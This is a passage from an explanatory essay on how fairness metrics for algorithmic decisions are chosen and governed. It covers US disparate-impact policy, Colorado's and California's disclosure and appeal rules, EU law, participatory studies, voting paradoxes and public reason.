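The four-fifths rule is part of the disparate impact doctrine, which can make an employer liable for a practice that disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it. Since 2025 the federal government has been abandoning this doctrine. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give it low priority. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The Justice Department argued in its press release that the guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination, because unequal results could make them liable regardless of their likely intent.

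Federal hiring regulations dropped their references to the guidelines on 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has removed its advice on hiring algorithms from its website, according to the National Law Review. It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The federal regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026. The administration also wants to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of employers report the demographic make-up of their workforces, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Without these reports, regulators would have more trouble detecting unequal results.

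The statute has not changed. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that disparate-impact liability will outlast the guidelines, and experts in Maurer (2026), *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'*, warned employers not to give up their checks. Employers could therefore still be sued, but they will have less official guidance on what ratio should worry them.

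The two sides of this dispute disagree about what people are owed. The Justice Department fears that an employer who watches group rates will start choosing people by race, while supporters of disparate-impact liability fear that ignoring those rates will keep out people whom earlier discrimination left with weaker records. In 1991 Congress tried to satisfy both by banning race-norming and writing disparate impact into Title VII in the same Act. Thirty-five years later the argument continues, and it is now partly about what the Constitution allows. Legislators have an authority to decide that a software company lacks, and the law can settle for a time what an employer may do. But a new administration can reopen the question, and winning would not show that its view of fairness was correct.

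### Colorado and the European Union

Lawmakers can also decline to choose a metric. In 2024, Colorado passed a law that required users of AI systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The law never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026, and in May the state replaced it with an act that mainly imposes notice and other procedural duties.

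The new act applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about loans, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and public services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists no duty for companies to compare groups. A company must tell people that it uses an automated system, explain the system's role within 30 days of an adverse decision, let people correct false data and offer them a human review. Existing discrimination law still applies, but the act gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action.

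The state Senate passed the final version by 34 votes to 1. This may be because people with different ideas of fairness agree more easily on procedures than on results, or because weaker duties meet less resistance. The dispute has since moved to the attorney general's detailed rules. The US Chamber of Commerce asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The privacy organisation EPIC and two other groups want stronger rules.

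European law also gives little guidance. Peter Davis and Sebastian Schwemer examined how four EU laws use the word "fairness", in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026). In data protection law, fairness governs how organisations process personal data, not how an AI system treats people. The Digital Markets Act mostly uses the word for the aim of "fair markets", and the binding terms of the Digital Services Act never apply it to an algorithm. The AI Act mentions fairness in its recitals, which explain the law's purposes, but does not require any system to be fair. The European Parliament had proposed a fairness principle, but the final text omits it.

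Davis and Schwemer expect that if fairness acquires any practical content under the AI Act, it will come from harmonised standards or from duties of transparency and non-discrimination. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. If one of these standards prescribed a fairness metric, a technical committee that voters cannot remove would have made a moral choice that the legislature avoided, though its members may understand equalised odds better than most politicians do.

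### Negotiating a metric

Luo and colleagues tested whether people without AI expertise could agree on a fairness metric. They recruited 18 people aged 18 to 47 and showed them a model that rated German loan applicants. Software explained eight metrics with charts and individual cases. In a one-hour session, each person ranked three metrics and set the largest gaps they would tolerate. The researchers then formed three teams of six, separating people with similar preferences, and gave each team an hour to agree unanimously on a metric. One person did not attend.

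People entered the team negotiations with different first choices. Seven had chosen conditional statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates among people who share a relevant characteristic, such as their job. Six had chosen counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing only a trait such as sex leave the result unchanged. Five had chosen consistency, which requires similar people to get similar results. Two of these people had ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency equal first. Nobody had ranked ordinary statistical parity first.

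| Team | How it negotiated | What it agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority votes shortened the list, then the team split three to three | Conditional statistical parity, with counterfactual fairness as a backup |
| 2 | Everyone explained their choices and nobody changed their mind | Conditional statistical parity, with counterfactual fairness and consistency as backups |
| 3 | Two camps debated, and some members did most of the talking | Counterfactual fairness, then conditional statistical parity |

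One member of Team 1 proposed judging applicants by the group metric first, then using counterfactual fairness to reassess anyone who complained. Team 2 tried voting after its discussion failed, but would accept only a unanimous result. As in Pierson's classroom experiment, exchanging reasons did not necessarily bring people's views closer together.

All three teams reached agreement by combining metrics, and the order in which they combined them could matter a lot. For example, if the lender equalised approval rates by using a lower cut-off for women, it would fail the counterfactual test. Teams 1 and 2 would probably accept this, but Team 3 would probably object. The teams did not have to resolve such a case, and no real loan depended on their answer. The experiment shows that small groups can compromise within an hour, but another group may reach a different compromise, and a hard case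 could reopen the disagreement.

### Choosing indicators at Kiva

Kiva is an American nonprofit whose website lets people lend small sums, most often $25, to borrowers around the world. Its recommendations influence which borrowers get funded. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026), nine Kiva employees from five departments took part in three workshops, each with two one-hour sessions. They discussed which loans the site should show to a new lender and which it should email to an existing one, then chose indicators of whether the results were fair.

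Many of their concerns went beyond funding rates. One employee thought that a large, clear photograph of a smiling face could give a borrower an unfair advantage. Another suggested rotating loans through the most visible positions, as a farmers' market might rotate its stalls. A third worried that Kiva would be "playing God" if it told lenders which loans were fair or had the most impact.

Each workshop agreed on three indicators. The most popular were lender conversion, which one participant described as the number of lenders who keep coming back, and the funding rates of loans that were nearly funded or about to expire. No workshop could combine its indicators into an overall measure, because nobody knew how improving one would affect the others. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues instead plan a dashboard that shows several indicators, so that staff with different ideas of fairness can discuss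 the same figures without first agreeing on a definition.

No borrowers or lenders took part. The researchers had no access to lenders' details and thought that recruiting borrowers around the world would raise practical and ethical difficulties, so employees spoke for both groups. This may have affected the choice of lender conversion as an indicator. One employee argued that returning lenders deposit more money and so help more borrowers. That is plausible, but returning lenders also help Kiva, and a borrower whose loan they never choose gets nothing from them and might have proposed a different indicator.

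### Majorities that go in circles

Voting can produce a decision when discussion does not. In WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues presented in 2019, donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food. Each participant helped build a model of their own preferences, partly by comparing pairs of possible recipients. For each donation, every model ranked the recipients, and the system combined the rankings using the Borda count, which awards points for each position. This vote was about who should receive food, not which fairness metric to use.

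A direct vote on metrics faces a problem that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose three people rank three metrics like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity | Predictive parity |
| Sam | Equal opportunity | Predictive parity | Statistical parity |
| Tara | Predictive parity | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity |

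Rosa and Tara prefer statistical parity to equal opportunity. Rosa and Sam prefer equal opportunity to predictive parity. Sam and Tara prefer predictive parity to statistical parity. Whichever metric they adopt, two of the three would prefer the same alternative. If they vote in rounds, whoever sets the order can determine the winner. Someone who wants predictive parity can get it by first putting statistical parity against equal opportunity, then putting the winner, statistical parity, against predictive parity. The Borda count gives a three-way tie.

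The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, including that no single person dictates the result. But majority preferences do not always form a cycle. In the rankings of Luo and colleagues' 18 participants, conditional statistical parity beats every other metric head to head, if we treat the metrics a participant did not list as tied for last. It beats counterfactual fairness by 11 to 6, with one participant listing neither.

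The runner-up depends on how the choices are counted. Counterfactual fairness comes second if only first choices count, but consistency comes second, by 23 points to 21, if a first choice earns three points, a second two and a third one. Team 3 ranked counterfactual fairness above the metric that would have won a majority of all 18.

People can vote more easily on how large a gap to allow. If each person prefers limits closer to their own, the middle value cannot lose a majority vote to any other. The participants' limits for a gap between two groups ranged from 0% to 30%, with a middle value of 9%. Luo and colleagues mention averaging the limits as an option, and the average here is almost the same. The middle value is harder to manipulate than the average, because a person who wants 5% cannot lower it by claiming to want 0%.

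### What comparisons of two cases leave out

Many systems learn people's values by repeatedly asking them to choose between two outcomes in a particular case. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that these questions can miss the kind of value a fairness metric expresses. Suppose the lender has money for one more loan and asks Rosa to choose between two equally creditworthy applicants, one from group A and one from group B. Rosa favours statistical parity, so her answer depends on how many people in each group the lender has already approved. If she doesn't know those numbers, she has to guess, and the software records only which applicant she chose.

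Flanigan and Si call a value "inseparable" when what it requires in one case depends on what the rule does in other cases. Proportionality and equal treatment are examples. They show that software can misinterpret some inseparable values and that others do not show up in people's answers at all, so no number of comparisons would reveal them, even to a researcher who suspected they were there.

Forced choices also hide indecision. Rosa might be torn between an applicant from a disadvantaged group and one who is more likely to repay, or she might not care which of two identical applicants gets the loan. If she has to choose, the software records a preference either way. In simulations, the software needed considerably fewer questions to learn people's preferences accurately when they could say they were undecided.

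Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly about their priorities and using the answers to interpret their choices. This would help a provider discover that Rosa wants parity. But their analysis concerns one person at a time, so the provider would still have to reconcile Rosa's priorities with Sam's and Tara's.

### An equal share of influence

When a majority wins a vote, the minority may have no influence on the result. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, propose giving everyone equal influence over the choice. They consider a group that repeatedly chooses among options that benefit its members differently. In a group of three, each person controls a third of the total probability and can assign it only to a favourite option. If two people prefer the first option and one prefers the second, the group should choose the first option two-thirds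 of the time and the second one-third of the time.

A score shows how close a policy comes to this standard. Suppose the group chooses each option half the time. The two people who prefer the first option are owed a third each, but only a half is available for them to share. The third person receives her full third, so the score is:

1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6

Majority rule would always choose the first option and would score 2/3.

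Caiata and colleagues describe two children who both like the front seat of a car best, then the back right, then the back left. One always sits in the back right, while the other alternates between the front and the back left. A measure of overall benefit could treat them as equal, although only one ever gets the front seat. The researchers also prove that equal influence can conflict with fair outcomes, so someone has to make a moral choice between the two.

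Under this rule, Rosa, Sam and Tara would each get their favourite metric a third of the time. That avoids the circle, but it works better for sharing seats in a car than for making loans, because a lender that switched metrics every month could approve an applicant in January and refuse an identical one in February. Few supporters of any metric would call that fair. The method also gives people whom a decision hardly affects as much influence as people who could lose their homes.

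### Reasons that opponents could accept

Reuben Binns argues that when a provider has to defend its system to someone who rejects its values, it should use what Rawls called public reason. Rawls thought that citizens who disagree about religion and the good life should justify basic political decisions by reasons that all reasonable people could accept. Binns proposes that a provider should be able to explain in such terms why it trusts its predictions and why it uses them as it does. Caiata and colleagues mention a similar principle, that a decision is legitimate only if the people subject to it could not reasonably reject it.

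Our lender could explain that it chose equal opportunity because a creditworthy person should not have a worse chance of a loan for belonging to group B. A supporter of statistical parity might disagree with the choice but could recognise the reason as relevant. The lender would give her no reason to accept a refusal if it said that this was the only metric its system met, or if it cited a religious doctrine that ranks group A above group B.

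Public reason narrows the choice of metric but may not settle it. A supporter of predictive parity can also give a reason that others could accept, that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. If both metrics can be justified this way, public reason may lead to agreement only on clear violations, which is the more modest kind of consensus that moral argument could support.

People may also disagree about who is reasonable. A provider could dismiss its critics as too emotional, as the manager of Amsterdam's pilot did with the Participation Council. Rawls was writing about the basic powers of the state, so the requirement applies more clearly to a welfare office than to a private business. A lender falls somewhere between the two, because it is a private company but its refusals can determine where people live.

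### Disclosure and appeal

Reasons are of little use to people who never hear them. Colorado's act and new rules in California, which both apply from 1 January 2027, give people rights to information and sometimes to an appeal. The following comparison draws on Zweifel-Keegan (2026), *A view from DC*, and on the Colorado legislature's summary:

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Notice that the company uses an automated system | Notice of how the system works and of the right to opt out |
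| After the decision | A plain-language account of the system's role, if the outcome is adverse | Access to how the system processed the person's data and what it produced |
| Correction | False data, but not opinions, predictions or scores | A general right to correct data, outside these rules |
| Challenge | Human review of an adverse decision | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |

California's rules cover only systems that replace human decisions. A company can avoid them if someone who understands the output reviews it and has the authority to change the result. Colorado's rules also cover systems that assist a human, if the output affects the decision more than trivially.

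According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), a bank will have to show customers all the data an AI system used to deny them a loan. Our refused applicant in B might find that the lender had recorded the wrong income, have it corrected and get the loan. But her own data would not show her that the lender approves 50% of A and only 20% of B. Even if she knew this and appealed, a human reviewer would normally check whether the lender's existing rules had been applied correctly, without reconsidering the choice of metric behind them.

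Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's draft rules, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that people invited to appeal a decision also need to know its grounds so that they can investigate what may be wrong with it. Thornhill asks for records of what human reviewers considered, which would help expose an employer or lender that rejected every appeal automatically. By the same reasoning, people contesting a fairness metric would need the group figures, the provider's reasons for choosing the metric, and someone with the power to change it.

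### Consultation as cover, and the outvoted

Consulting people can make a decision look legitimate even if nothing they say could change it. The teams in Luo and colleagues' study could choose how to measure a credit model's fairness, but they could not decide that a bank should not score people at all. Amsterdam's Participation Council did tell the city not to score people, but the city went ahead with the pilot. A provider can make consultation more than a formality by asking before it builds the system, saying in advance which answers would stop the project, and publishing its reply to any advice it rejects.

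Companies can use other procedures to deflect criticism too. An employer can advertise a completed bias audit without mentioning that the law sets no pass mark. A lender can choose the metric that suits it and come up with acceptable reasons afterwards. The lender's conduct is less serious than it sounds, because its reasons can be good whatever its motive, and critics can test them once the lender publishes them. It is harder for critics to check a company that designs the workshop, invites the participants and writes the summary.

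A fair vote can still fail to protect the people who bear the harm. Our lender refuses 140 applicants who would have repaid, 100 in A and 40 in B. They make up 7% of its 2,000 applicants, so the other 93% could outvote them. They also could not organise, because nobody finds out which refused applicants would have repaid. Equal influence would guarantee them 7% of the probability, which reflects their number but not what they have at stake.

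Giving more votes to the people most at risk would help, but someone would have to decide who they are. Requiring unanimity would protect every participant, but it would also let any one of them keep the existing rule in place. It would do nothing for people who don't take part, such as Kiva's borrowers, who could not have vetoed an indicator chosen in a workshop they did not attend.

Public reason would protect the minority differently, by requiring the majority to give a reason that the minority's members could accept. This works only if someone other than the majority or the provider, such as a court, judges the reason. Under disparate-impact law, a single worker can challenge a test that most of her colleagues are happy with, and the employer has to justify it. The Justice Department would reply that such cases can lead employers to discriminate against other workers, who are also entitled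 to a reason.
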